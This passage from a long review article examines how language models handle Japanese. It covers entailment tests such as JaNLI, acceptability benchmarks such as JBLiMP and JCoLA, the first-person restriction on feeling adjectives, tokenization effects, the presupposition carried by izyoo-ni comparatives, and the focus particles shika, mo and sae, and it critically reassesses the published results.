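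The 700 added problems helped Japanese BERT greatly, but they came from the same templates as the test, so familiarity with those templates may explain part of the gain. Even after this training, the better Japanese model correctly answered only 67% of the swapped-particle problems whose answer was *no*, and 4% of such problems with passives.

JaNLI's labels are open to dispute. People scored only 85% on causatives. For example, "The teacher made the boy swim in the sea" is labelled as entailing "The boy is swimming in the sea". Yanaka and Mineshima suggest that people answered *no* because the second sentence implies that the boy is swimming of his own free will. The change from past to present tense seems an equally good reason to answer *no*.

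#### Newer models

The BERT models in these studies are tiny by current standards, so their failures are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would do with the same sentences. JaNLI and JSICK are still in use, and *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) lists both among its data from the Japanese evaluation suite llm-jp-eval. But Liu and colleagues' *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) groups its results from that suite by kind of task, so the results do not show how well LLM-jp-4 handles a swapped particle.

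Indirect evidence suggests that the old shortcut has survived in some form. Mikami and colleagues name it as a possible cause of the errors that models from 2024 make on comparatives, and Mikami and Yanaka conclude that current models still rely too much on surface similarity when they judge focus particles. Neither study tests whether a model confuses the subject with the object.

*LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) tests inferences about the perfect, the kind of meaning that English expresses with "has eaten", in Chinese and Japanese, with mixed results. Claude 3.5 did best, more than 10% ahead of GPT-4 in both languages, and most models scored within 5% of each other in the two languages. Larger versions of Swallow and Qwen3 tended to do worse than smaller ones.

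### Choosing the acceptable sentence

Acceptability tests concern whether a sentence is possible in Japanese, not what it means. Someya and Oseki (2023) built *JBLiMP*, a set of 331 minimal pairs, from examples in a linguistics journal. They started with 367 pairs, had fifteen native speakers judge each one, and dropped the 36 on which most speakers disagreed with the linguists.

A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score. Raw probability would penalize long sentences and rare words, so Someya and Oseki used a measure called SLOR:

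SLOR = [log p(sentence) − log p(words alone)] / N,

where N is the number of tokens and p(words alone) is the probability the sentence would have if each token simply appeared at its usual frequency, regardless of context. The result is high when the context makes the words much more likely than their frequency alone would.

The pairs cover 11 phenomena. For four of them, the table shows an example and the percentage accuracy of the best model overall and of individual native speakers. An asterisk marks the unacceptable sentence or phrase.

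| Phenomenon | Example | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of noun phrases | *kinō mi-ta hito* / \**kinō mi-ta no hito* ("the person I saw yesterday") | 95.7 | 97.7 |
| Verbs and their particles | *Tarō-ga Hanako-ni au* / \**Tarō-ga Hanako-o au* ("Taro meets Hanako") | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| What a pronoun can refer to | "The person who saw him for the first time criticized Taro" / \*"... criticized everyone" | 59.0 | 82.1 |
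| Fit between subject and predicate | *Watashi-wa samui desu* ("I am cold") / \**Anata-wa samui desu* ("You are cold") | 53.6 | 89.6 |
| All 11 phenomena | | 78.0 | 90.9 |

In the pronoun example, the Japanese word for "him" can refer to Taro but not to each member of "everyone" in turn. The last of the four phenomena also includes honorific verbs, which must suit the subject's status.

The best model, a small one in the style of GPT-2, was good at choosing particles and building noun phrases, but on the fit between subject and predicate it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someya and Oseki attribute the low score to distance, since a subject can be far from its verb. Distance can't be the only cause, because in *Anata-wa samui desu* ("You are cold") the subject is right next to the predicate. To judge that sentence, the model would have to know whose feelings a speaker can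 state as fact.

The test is easier than one might expect of material from a linguistics journal. A simple program that only counts which tokens tend to follow the previous four scored 74.0%, not far below the best model, so many of the grammatical errors must be detectable from a few neighbouring words. Some categories also have too few pairs to interpret, with four in one and two in another.

#### Acceptable or not, one sentence at a time

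A related test, *JCoLA*, presents sentences one at a time. Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki (2023) collected 10,020 sentences, most from textbooks and handbooks and the rest from journal articles. They trained nine models on 6,919 of the textbook sentences to label each sentence "acceptable" or "unacceptable", then tested them on the remaining sentences.

Most of the sentences are acceptable, so accuracy alone is misleading. Someya and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a model's answers follow the labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the answers are unrelated to the labels, as when a model gives the same answer every time. The last row of the table is calculated from the share of acceptable sentences in each part of the collection.

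| | Textbooks: accuracy | Textbooks: MCC | Journals: accuracy | Journals: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Japanese model | 86.4% | 0.46 | 82.2% | 0.51 |
| Best multilingual model | 83.1% | 0.21 | 77.2% | 0.32 |
| Individual native speakers | 76.0% | 0.38 | 85.4% | 0.65 |
| Always "acceptable" | 83.4% | 0 | 73.2% | 0 |

Several models were more accurate than individual people on the textbook sentences, but this does not mean that they know Japanese grammar better than native speakers. The labels are linguists' opinions, some from the 1960s and 1970s, and the models had trained on thousands of those opinions. People matched the labels less often than a rule that accepts every sentence would.

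The journal sentences give a different result mainly because of filtering rather than difficulty. Someya and colleagues removed 380 of them because most native speakers disagreed with the linguist, but they didn't filter the textbook sentences this way. This was bound to raise human scores on the journal sentences. The models' results on these sentences are still useful for comparing constructions. Their average MCC was 0.60 on plain sentences, such as "John read a book", and 0.25 on the other phenomena.

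#### The newest scores

Researchers still use JBLiMP to follow what models learn during training. Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to test *Dango*, a 1.8B model trained on Japanese text from which they had removed nearly all the English. They compared it with a model trained on the same Japanese text without this filtering and with an early version of LLM-jp-3, whose training text was about half English. All three models have the same size, architecture and tokenizer.

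Dango scored highest on JBLiMP after 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, but by 100 billion the three models were about level, even though LLM-jp-3 had been trained on only about half as much Japanese as Dango. A large share of English in the training data therefore seems to slow the learning of these patterns but not prevent it. This result is weaker evidence about a model like Llama 2, which was trained on hardly any Japanese.

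JBLiMP scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate, uses only four of the phenomena. It leaves out those that depend on words far apart in the sentence, partly because earlier models scored as low as 17% on some of them. That figure matches the score for the category with just two pairs. The four remaining phenomena contain 217 of the 331 pairs, including the ones on which even small models already did well, so high scores on them would be expected.

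### "My mother is cold"

The pair about feeling cold tests a rule that English does not have. In Japanese, speakers can directly state only their own inner feelings, such as cold, pain or loneliness. When describing someone else, they have to say that the person seems to have the feeling or shows signs of it.

| Japanese | Word for word | Meaning | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Watashi-wa samui.* | I-TOPIC feel.cold | I feel cold. | yes |
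| *Haha-wa samui.* | mother-TOPIC feel.cold | My mother feels cold. (intended) | no |
| *Haha-wa samu-sō da.* | mother-TOPIC feel.cold-SEEM is | My mother seems to feel cold. | yes |
| *Haha-wa samu-gatte-iru.* | mother-TOPIC feel.cold-SHOWING.SIGNS | My mother is showing signs of feeling cold. | yes |

Linguists call this the first-person restriction on psychological predicates. The verb endings *-tai* ("want to") and *-tagaru* ("shows signs of wanting to") differ in the same way.

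The restriction depends on meaning and setting. A mother can say *Haha-wa samui* about herself, and a novelist who knows what every character feels can write it about someone else. So a model will have read some sentences of this form. It has to learn that they are wrong in ordinary conversation, mostly from the fact that speakers avoid them there.

Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*, tested the rule on six models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. They combined the subjects "I" and "mother" with ten adjectives of feeling and ten ordinary ones, such as *wakai* ("young"), to make four types of sentence. A model that has learned the rule should have lower perplexity on each of the three acceptable types than on the wrong one. The table shows median perplexities.

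| Model | Wrong: "Mother feels cold" | "I feel cold" | "Mother is young" | "Mother seems cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 20,000 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 20,000 |
| Llama 2 | 33,000 | 120,000 | 5,900 | 49,000 |
| Llama 3 | 6,900 | 91,000 | 4,500 | 37,000 |
| Weblab | 2,000,000 | 610,000 | 730,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Swallow (from Llama 2) | 1,200 | 1,900 | 1,200 | 4,100 |
| Swallow-MS | 1,900 | 3,200 | 2,900 | 3,300 |

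Only Weblab, a Japanese-specialised model, had lower perplexity on all three acceptable types. The paper labels two comparisons (a) and (b) in the text but swaps the labels in the results table, so it is safer to go by the descriptions.

Training on much more Japanese did not teach Swallow the rule. Its perplexity is far lower than that of its parent, Llama 2, on all four types, as expected from the extra training. But its perplexity on the correct form, "Mother seems cold", is 3.4 times as high as on the wrong form, compared with 1.5 times for Llama 2. Swallow's tokenizer appears to differ from Llama 2's, so the extra text may not be the only reason for these differences.

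#### How much do these numbers show?

The best of the three comparisons is between "Mother feels cold" and "Mother seems cold", where only the ending changes. "I feel cold" and "Mother feels cold" differ only in their subject, but the perplexity of the whole sentence also depends on the probability the model assigns to "I" or "mother" as the opening word. Llama 3's perplexity is 13 times as high on "I feel cold" as on "Mother feels cold", which might have little to do with the rule. "Mother is young" uses a different adjective, and some adjectives are more common than others.

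Even in this comparison, lower perplexity guarantees that a sentence is more probable only if both sentences have the same number of tokens, because perplexity is an average over tokens. Gambardella and colleagues write that lower perplexity means exactly that the model is more likely to produce the sentence, since only the final tokens differ. But a sentence of four tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10¹², and a sentence of six tokens with a perplexity of 500 is about 15,000 times less likely.

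Weblab's perplexity of 2 million on the wrong form is also oddly high. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of that vocabulary, which is far below 2 million for all of these models. Very short sentences without context can produce such values when a model gives most of the probability to other tokens. But Weblab gave all four types extremely low probabilities, so the higher ones for the acceptable types are weak evidence that it has learned the rule.

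### Is the tokenizer to blame?

Gambardella and colleagues think most of the models fail because of how their tokenizers split the adjectives. With byte fallback, a model has to predict each byte of a character in turn, which they say can lower the probabilities by several orders of magnitude.

Llama 3 handled one group of adjectives well, including *samui* ("cold") and *itai* ("painful"). Adjectives that end in *-shii*, such as *kanashii* ("sad") and *sabishii* ("lonely"), cause byte fallback when they take the "seems" ending, meaning that the tokenizer splits a character into bytes. The model then assigns the correct *kanashi-sō* ("seems sad") a low probability because of its spelling, regardless of what it has learned about how Japanese describes other people's feelings.

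To check this, they left out the *-shii* adjectives and calculated Llama 3's median perplexities again.

| Llama 3 | All adjectives of feeling | Only well-tokenized ones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "Mother seems cold" | 37,000 | 1,300 |
| Wrong: "Mother feels cold" | 6,900 | 3,900 |

The perplexity of the correct form fell by a factor of about 28 and that of the wrong form by a factor of less than 2, leaving the correct form with the lower perplexity. This is the best evidence for the explanation, but it comes from five adjectives in each group, and the groups differ in meaning as well as in spelling. Most of the *-shii* adjectives describe emotions, such as sadness and embarrassment, while three of the five in the other group describe the physical sensations of cold, heat and pain. Llama 3's training data may contain more sentences about people who seem cold than about people who seem embarrassed.

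Gambardella and colleagues cite Weblab, which did prefer the correct forms, as support for the explanation. Its unmodified English tokenizer lacks tokens even for the characters in such basic words as *taberu* ("eat"). They argue that it splits every sentence equally badly, so no form is at a special disadvantage. About 66% of Weblab's tokens on the test sentences came from byte fallback, but the figures were also high for Llama 2 (49%) and Mistral (43%), which did not prefer the correct forms. These averages cannot show whether the splitting was equally bad across forms, as the explanation requires.

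#### What the models wrote

A translation experiment gives a more direct test, because it shows what the models produce. Gambardella and colleagues asked versions of Weblab and Llama 3 trained to follow instructions to translate English sentences that described a mother as cold, embarrassed, lonely or in pain. They collected 100 translations of each sentence from each model and sorted them by hand. The table shows how many used the ungrammatical direct form and how many were acceptable, either because they used a "seems" form or avoided the problem with another phrasing.

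| Feeling | Weblab: acceptable | Weblab: direct form | Llama 3: acceptable | Llama 3: direct form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 100 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Embarrassed | 100 | 0 | 32 | 39 |
| Lonely | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pain | 6 | 94 | 0 | 100 |

The remaining Llama 3 outputs were mistranslations or invalid Japanese. Overall, Weblab produced 206 acceptable translations out of 400, compared with 32 for Llama 3, although Llama 3 is generally stronger in Japanese. Gambardella and colleagues take this as support for their view that inconsistent tokenization is the root cause.

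The results for individual words fit that view poorly. Weblab wrote the wrong form every time for "lonely" and 94% of the time for "pain", although its evenly bad tokenization was supposed to prevent such errors. Llama 3 produced no acceptable translation of "cold" or "pain", although it tokenizes both well and so should have done best on them. It succeeded only with "embarrassed" (*hazukashii*), one of the *-shii* adjectives that were expected to cause errors.

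Gambardella and colleagues reply that the prompts and the models' parameters differed from those in the perplexity test, so some disagreement is unsurprising. That is fair, but it also means that tokenization alone does not predict which form a model will write. The English sentence may matter too, since a model could translate "My mother is cold" word for word, which produces the wrong form.

The amount of Japanese in the training data is another possible cause. Weblab and Llama 3 were trained on different texts in different proportions, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the data from those of the tokenizer. They also say that GPT-4o frequently makes the same kind of mistake, but they give only one example sentence and no error rate. That is too little evidence to judge GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

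Two experiments could separate the causes. One would train two models on the same text with different tokenizers. The other needs no new training. It would measure how much more a model favours the "seems" ending when the subject changes from "I" to "mother":

[log p(*samu-sō* | mother) − log p(*samui* | mother)] − [log p(*samu-sō* | I) − log p(*samui* | I)].

Both halves contain the same two forms of the adjective, so a penalty for awkward spelling largely cancels out if the tokenizer splits the forms the same way after either subject. A clearly positive result would mean that the model has learned to link the ending to the person who has the feeling, even if it still writes the wrong form because the right one is hard to spell.

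## Do models draw the right conclusions from Japanese comparisons?

A model can write grammatical Japanese and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Comparisons are a useful test because Japanese has two common ways to say that Taro is heavier than Hanako, and only one of them implies that Hanako is heavy. Mikami and colleagues tested 2024 models on both in May and June 2025. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the language models, but it nearly always missed this implication.

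### What a Japanese comparison implies

Japanese adjectives don't change form in a comparison, as English "heavy" does when it becomes "heavier". In *Taro-wa Hanako-yori omoi* (Taro-TOPIC Hanako-than heavy), only *yori* ("than") signals a comparison.

Linguists often analyse such sentences by treating "heavy" as a relation between a person and a weight. Let heavy(Taro, d) mean that Taro weighs at least d, and let θ be the weight at which a person starts to count as heavy. Then the two sentences become:

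Taro is heavy: heavy(Taro, θ)

Taro is heavier than Hanako: ∃d [heavy(Taro, d) ∧ ¬heavy(Hanako, d)]

The formula for the comparison means that Taro reaches some weight d that Hanako does not. It doesn't contain θ, so we can't infer from it whether either of them is heavy.

The other way to make the comparison replaces *yori* with *izyoo-ni* (also spelled *ijō ni*). A speaker who says *Taro-wa Hanako izyoo-ni omoi* takes for granted that Hanako is heavy. The closest English equivalent is probably "Taro is even heavier than Hanako". Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. It still holds when the speaker adds "might" or denies the sentence. For example, the *izyoo-ni* version of "Taro might be heavier than Hanako" leaves open who is heavier but still implies that Hanako is heavy.

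Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives*, list two other constructions with the same presupposition.

| Japanese | Translation | Is Hanako heavy? |
|---|---|---|
| *Taro-wa Hanako-yori omoi.* | Taro is heavier than Hanako. | unknown |
| *Taro-wa Hanako izyoo-ni omoi.* | Taro is heavier than Hanako. | yes |
| *Taro-wa Hanako to onaji kurai omoi.* | Taro is about as heavy as Hanako. | yes |
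| *Taro-wa Hanako hodo omoku nai.* | Taro is not as heavy as Hanako. | yes |

#### The dispute over *izyoo-ni*

Linguists disagree about where this implication comes from. Hayashishita (2007), in *Izyoo(ni)- and Gurai-comparatives*, argued that *izyoo-ni* compares how far each person exceeds the norm. On this account, "John is smarter than Mary" with *izyoo-ni* requires both of them to be smart, because someone below the norm does not exceed it. As evidence, Hayashishita noted that adding "but John is not smart at all" to this sentence sounds unnatural, while adding "but John is not extraordinarily smart" is fine. With *yori*, both continuations are natural.

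Kubota (2012), in *The Presuppositional Nature of izyoo(-ni) and gurai Comparatives*, objected that the implications about John and Mary behave differently. A speaker who had not expected John to be very tall can naturally use *izyoo-ni* to ask whether John is perhaps taller than Mary, but the same question sounds odd from a speaker who had not expected Mary to be very tall. Sentences with "might" and "if" follow the same pattern. Kubota concluded that an *izyoo-ni* comparison presupposes only that Mary is tall. In a plain statement, it follows that John is tall, because he is taller than someone tall.

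In *Reconfirming izyoo(ni)- and gurai-comparatives as comparisons of deviation*, Hayashishita (2017) replied that Kubota's observations also fit the original account. The dispute hardly affects the test, because both linguists agree that the plain *izyoo-ni* sentence about Taro and Hanako implies that Hanako is heavy.

It is less clear how widely ordinary speakers share these judgements. One reviewer of Kubota's paper thought that "John is taller than Mary, but he's rather short" might be acceptable with *izyoo-ni* in some contexts. Kubota disagreed, as did the native speakers consulted. Mikami and colleagues are native speakers, but they give no human score on the dataset to compare with the models'.

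### The test and the overall results

The dataset's JSeM templates fall into ten categories: basic comparatives, equatives ("as heavy as"), clausal comparatives ("than Hanako bought"), numbers, ambiguous sentences, time, quantifiers, absolute adjectives, presupposition and superlatives. Of the 4,304 problems, 2,524 are labeled *yes*, 466 *no* and 1,314 *unknown*, so a model must score above 58.6% to do better than always answering *yes*.

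Mikami and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the Swallow models, which are built on Llama 3.1. They tested Llama and Swallow at the 8B and 70B sizes, with and without training to follow instructions. Each model received nine prompts translated from an English collection. Some prompts asked whether the model could "conclude" the hypothesis, and others asked whether the hypothesis was "true". The order of the premise, hypothesis and answer options also varied.

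GPT-4o scored highest of the language models. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and training to follow instructions also helped. Swallow outperformed its parent model, Llama, which is fairly good evidence that more Japanese text improves this kind of inference. This result does not show which constructions improved, and Swallow still made some of the same errors as Llama.

Every model's accuracy varied with the prompt, especially for the instruction-trained Llama 8B and for Swallow 70B without instruction training. In a smaller experiment on 71 JSeM problems, Mikami and colleagues found that even the order in which the prompt listed the three possible answers affected accuracy. Swallow 8B, without instruction training, scored 61.9% with the order "entailment, contradiction, neutral" but 22.5% with "contradiction, entailment, neutral". With the second order, it found all eight contradictions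 but only 19% of the entailments, so it was mostly choosing the first answer on the list.

### Four kinds of error

The table gives an example of each error that Mikami and colleagues describe.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taro-wa Hanako-yori omoi.* "Taro is heavier than Hanako." | *Taro-wa omoi.* "Taro is heavy." | *unknown* | *yes* |
| *Taro-wa Jiro-to onaji-kurai-no omosa-da.* "Taro is about the same weight as Jiro." | *Taro-wa Jiro-yori omoi.* "Taro is heavier than Jiro." | *unknown* | *no* |
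| *Taro-wa Hanako izyoo-ni omoi.* "Taro is heavier than Hanako." | *Hanako-wa omoi.* "Hanako is heavy." | *yes* | *unknown* |
| *Taro-wa Jiro ka Saburo-yori omoi.* "Taro is heavier than Jiro or Saburo." | *Taro-wa Jiro-yori omoi.* "Taro is heavier than Jiro." | *unknown* | *yes* |

#### "Heavier" taken as "heavy"

The models often wrongly concluded from "Taro is heavier than Hanako" that Taro is heavy. Mikami and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the words the two sentences share. This overlap is especially misleading in Japanese, because removing *Hanako-yori* ("than Hanako") from the first sentence leaves exactly the second. In English, "heavier" would also have to become "heavy".

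The models may instead have inferred from the comparison that Taro is heavy. Mikami and colleagues offer this explanation for GPT-4o's errors in the smaller experiment. Changing the hypothesis to "Taro is not light", which shares few words with the premise, would help to separate the two explanations. A model that still answered *yes* would be misunderstanding the comparison.

#### "About the same" taken as "exactly the same"

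English "as heavy as" normally means "at least as heavy as", so it rules out Taro being lighter. The Japanese sentence only means that the weights are close, so Taro may be slightly heavier or slightly lighter. When asked whether Taro is heavier, the models tended to answer *no*, apparently because they took the weights to be equal. This seems the least serious of the errors, since a person who hears in everyday conversation that two people weigh about the same might also say that neither is heavier.

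#### The missed presupposition

The shared-word shortcut doesn't explain GPT-4o's failure on *izyoo-ni*. Both words of the hypothesis "Hanako is heavy" appear in the premise in the same order, so the shortcut would give the correct answer, *yes*. In the smaller experiment, GPT-4o answered *unknown* to a problem of this form about who gets up early. That would be correct if the sentence contained *yori*, so GPT-4o seems to treat *izyoo-ni* as just another word for "than".

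Conversely, a weaker model that answers *yes* because of shared words will get these problems right even if it cannot interpret *izyoo-ni*. A fairer test would pair each problem with an otherwise identical one containing *yori*. A model that distinguishes the two words should answer *yes* to the *izyoo-ni* version and *unknown* to the *yori* version.

#### "Heavier than Jiro or Saburo"

In English, "Taro is heavier than Jiro or Saburo" can mean that Taro is heavier than both. The formula for comparisons shows why. If "or" belongs inside the "than" phrase, the negation applies to both names:

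∃d [heavy(Taro, d) ∧ ¬(heavy(Jiro, d) ∨ heavy(Saburo, d))]

Denying "Jiro or Saburo reaches d" means denying it of each, so Taro reaches a weight that neither of them does. According to Mikami and colleagues, the Japanese sentence does not allow this reading. It can only mean that Taro is heavier than one of them, without specifying which:

∃d [heavy(Taro, d) ∧ ¬heavy(Jiro, d)] ∨ ∃d [heavy(Taro, d) ∧ ¬heavy(Saburo, d)]

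The Japanese sentence therefore leaves open whether Taro is heavier than Jiro. Llama and Swallow tended to answer *yes*, which is correct for the English translation. Both models learned first and mainly from English, so Mikami and colleagues suggest that they may have interpreted the Japanese sentence as if it were its English translation.

Their results don't rule out simpler explanations. The hypothesis again contains only words from the premise, so the shortcut also leads to *yes*. The models might also reason badly about "or" in general. Asking whether "Taro met Jiro or Saburo" implies "Taro met Jiro" would test this, because the answer is *unknown* in both languages. If a model got this right in Japanese but still failed on the comparison, that would be better evidence of English interference.

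### Does a solved example help?

Mikami and colleagues next tested GPT-4o and the instruction-trained 70B versions of Llama and Swallow by adding one solved example to the prompt that had produced the highest accuracy without examples. When the example had the same template and label as the problem, all three models improved, Swallow by far the most.

They then used closely related examples with a different label, in the categories where this was possible. GPT-4o did slightly better than without an example, Llama did worse, and Swallow's accuracy fell sharply. We would expect both Swallow's large gain and its large loss from a model that often copies the example's label. Its improvement with matching labels is therefore poor evidence that it learned how Japanese comparisons work.

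One example in the paper casts some doubt on the test with different labels. In it, models must decide whether "Taro is as heavy as Jiro" implies "Taro is heavier than Jiro". Mikami and colleagues write that adding the premise "Jiro is heavy" changes the answer to *yes*, but the two could still weigh the same. The premise would change the answer to *yes* if the conclusion were "Taro is heavy". The paper may just give the wrong problem number, but if the experiment used the example as described, some of its labels were wrong.

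Mikami and Yanaka's later study of focus particles independently supports the conclusion about Swallow. The 70B model's accuracy rose from 70% without examples to 98% with one example that had the correct label. It was 82% with three examples, one for each label.

GPT-4o shows the opposite problem. Even when given an example with the right label, it solved only 4.9% of the presupposition problems on which Mikami and colleagues then tried a different method, so it was clearly not copying the label. Under the same conditions, Llama solved none of the problems with phrases like "heavier than Jiro or Saburo".

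### A program that works out the logic

Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka had also built a program called ccg-jcomp, which judges comparisons by logic rather than by patterns learned from text. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the sentence into words and works out their grammatical structure.
2. It corrects the structure where the general-purpose grammar software handles comparisons badly. For instance, it joins *izyoo* and *ni* into one word, and it adds a silent element to "Taro is heavy" that supplies the threshold θ.
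3. It looks up a piece of logic for each word and combines the pieces into a formula for the whole sentence.
4. It gives the formulas to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. If the prover can derive the hypothesis from the premises, the answer is *yes*. If it can derive the hypothesis's negation, the answer is *no*. If it can do neither within 20 seconds each, the answer is *unknown*.

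The prover also needs general facts about adjectives. One is that if Taro reaches some weight that Jiro does not, then Taro reaches every weight that Jiro does. The prover can then derive "Taro is heavier than 70 kg" from "Taro is heavier than Jiro" and "Jiro is heavier than 70 kg".

Presuppositions need special treatment because ordinary logic loses them under negation. If the program simply joined the comparison p and the presupposition q with "and", denying the sentence would give ¬(p ∧ q), which is true even when q is false. The program therefore keeps the two apart:

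⟨∃d [heavy(Taro, d) ∧ ¬heavy(Hanako, d)], heavy(Hanako, θ)⟩

Negation changes only the first part, and the program joins the parts just before the proof, so "Hanako is heavy" follows whether or not the speaker denies the comparison.

Mikami and colleagues compared the program with three language models on the 71 JSeM problems. They gave the language models no solved examples and averaged each model's scores over six prompts.

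| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always *yes* | 59.2 |
| Swallow 8B | 54.9 |
| Swallow 70B | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 |
| ccg-jcomp | 84.5 |

The program's lead over GPT-4o is only about five problems, too few to show that it is better in general. The program also had an advantage because its rules deal specifically with Japanese comparisons, and the Swallow models in this experiment were not trained to follow instructions. However, the program solved *izyoo-ni* problems that GPT-4o rarely could.

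The rule-based program fails when its rules don't cover a sentence, as in two problems that GPT-4o solved. It could not process "This stick is more bent than that one", because Japanese expresses "bent" with the verb *magaru* ("bend") and the program expected an adjective. It also failed on a sentence about winning "more orders than the APCOM contract", because it had no rule for the reading in which that contract is one of the orders.

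### Giving language models the logical forms

Mikami and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They chose the problems that GPT-4o and Llama 70B still failed after seeing an ordinary solved example. The new prompt contained an example with its sentences translated into the program's formulas. The model had to write formulas for the new sentences, explain its reasoning and then answer.

| Model | Problems | Ordinary example | Example with logical forms |
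|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | presupposition | 4.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 70B | "Jiro or Saburo" | 0% | 14.8% |

These percentages are consistent with sets of 61 problems, about as many as one template produces. If each set was that size, GPT-4o went from 3 correct answers to 14 and Llama from 0 to 9. The gains are real but small, and may apply only to one or two sentence patterns.

The logical formulas may not account for all of the improvement, because the new prompt also defined the three labels and asked for an explanation, and either change could help by itself. Testing a prompt with these additions but no formulas would show how much the formulas contributed.

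Most of Llama's remaining errors came after it had written the formulas. In one case, it correctly translated the premise as "Taro is kinder than Jiro, or Taro is kinder than Saburo". It then concluded that Taro is kinder than Jiro, although "A or B" does not imply A. The English reading of the sentence can't explain this mistake, because Llama had already written down the Japanese one. But the prompt's example used the same sentence with a different adjective, so Llama could have copied the pattern, and its correct formulas do not show that it interpreted the sentence correctly in the earlier tests.

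The cause of GPT-4o's remaining errors is less clear. A complete formula for an *izyoo-ni* sentence includes the presupposition heavy(Hanako, θ), which is also the formula for the hypothesis. Once GPT-4o had written the presupposition, it would need hardly any more reasoning to infer the hypothesis. It may therefore have left the presupposition out, or written it down and then ignored it.

### What about newer models?

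GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and these Swallow models are now far behind the best available, and there seem to be no results yet for newer models on the comparatives dataset. Current models are much better at logic and would probably not conclude A from "A or B". The *izyoo-ni* problem may be harder to fix, because a model can't work out by logic that the word carries a presupposition and has to learn this from how Japanese speakers use it. The closest recent evidence suggests that presuppositions remain difficult. In Mikami and Yanaka's 2026 test of focus particles, GPT-5.2 answered 85% of all problems correctly but only 42% of those involving a presupposition.

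## Do models understand particles meaning "only", "also" and "even"?

*Shika* ("only"), *mo* ("also") and *sae* ("even") are everyday words, so models have probably seen them much more often than *izyoo-ni*. In November 2026, Mikami and Yanaka published a test of seven models on such particles. The best models usually drew the right conclusions from "only" but often missed what "also" and "even" presuppose.

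### Two words for "only"

| Japanese | Word for word | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| *Taro-shika ko-nakatta.* | Taro-only come-NOT.PAST | Only Taro came. |
| *Taro-dake-ga ki-ta.* | Taro-only-SUBJECT come-PAST | Only Taro came. |
| *Taro-wa ko-nakatta.* | Taro-TOPIC come-NOT.PAST | Taro did not come. |

The *shika* sentence and "Taro did not come" have the same negative verb but contradict each other. With *shika*, the negation applies to everyone except Taro:

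*Taro-shika ko-nakatta*: came(Taro) ∧ ∀x [x ≠ Taro → ¬came(x)]

*Taro-wa ko-nakatta*: ¬came(Taro)

The two formulas can't both be true.

*Focus particles, secondary meanings, and Lexical Resource Semantics* (Hasegawa and Koenig, 2011) argues that the negative ending in a *shika* sentence lacks some of the properties of ordinary negation. If Taro did not eat fruit, he did not eat apples. But a *shika* sentence meaning "only Taro ate fruit" does not imply that only Taro ate apples, because he may have eaten a pear instead. A model therefore has to treat the negative ending differently when *shika* comes before it.

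*Dake* describes the same facts with an affirmative verb, but it is not always interchangeable with *shika*. *The Semantics and Pragmatics of -dake in Japanese* (Tomioka, 2024) reports earlier findings that *dake* has a weaker negative meaning. *The Hidden Side of Exclusive Focus Particles* (Ido and Kubota, 2021) gives the example of someone who had only water for several weeks. They would use *dake* to explain how they survived, which draws attention to the water they had, and *shika* to explain why they were hungry, which draws attention to everything they lacked.

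### What "also" and "even" take for granted

*Taro-mo ki-ta* ("Taro also came") states that Taro came and presupposes that someone else did. This presupposition remains when the speaker denies the sentence or adds "might", as does the presupposition of *izyoo-ni*.

| Japanese | Word for word | Does it follow that Taro came? | That someone else came? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taro-mo ki-ta.* | Taro-also come-PAST | yes | yes |
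| *Taro-mo ki-ta toiuwakedewanai.* | Taro-also come-PAST it.is.not.that | no | yes |
| *Taro-mo ki-ta kamoshirenai.* | Taro-also come-PAST might | no | yes |

The last sentence means "Taro might have come too". It leaves Taro's attendance open but not the other person's.

Ido and Kubota show this by adding a second sentence. Suppose a speaker uses *mo* to say that Yoko's father might also come to a parent-teacher meeting, where "also" is understood to mean in addition to her mother. The speaker can continue, "But her father may not come." "But her mother may not come" sounds wrong, because the speaker has taken the mother's attendance for granted.

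Linguists agree less about *sae*. Mikami and Yanaka cite one analysis in which *Taro-sae ki-ta* ("Even Taro came") presupposes that someone else came, and another in which it doesn't seem to. In *Additive Presuppositions Are Derived Through Activating Focus Alternatives*, however, Szabolcsi calls this kind of presupposition uncontested for words like "too" and "even".

### "Only Taro and Jiro came"

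Some problems require a model to combine conclusions from two sentences. In one, the premise is *Taro to Jiro-dake-ga ki-ta* (Taro and Jiro-only-SUBJECT come-PAST, "Only Taro and Jiro came"), and the hypothesis is *Taro-dake-ga ki-ta* ("Only Taro came"). The correct answer is *no*, for these reasons:

1. In the premise, "came" applies to Taro and Jiro separately, so it follows that Jiro came.
2. The hypothesis excludes everyone but Taro, so it follows that Jiro did not come.
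3. Jiro can't both have come and not have come, so the sentences contradict each other.

The lexical overlap heuristic would lead a model to answer *yes*, because removing *to Jiro* ("and Jiro") from the premise leaves the hypothesis. In a pilot study that Mikami and Yanaka published in Japanese in March 2026, the models mostly answered *unknown*, which is also wrong. When asked to reason step by step, they tended to draw the right conclusion from one sentence without connecting it to what followed from the other.

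### The FoNLI test

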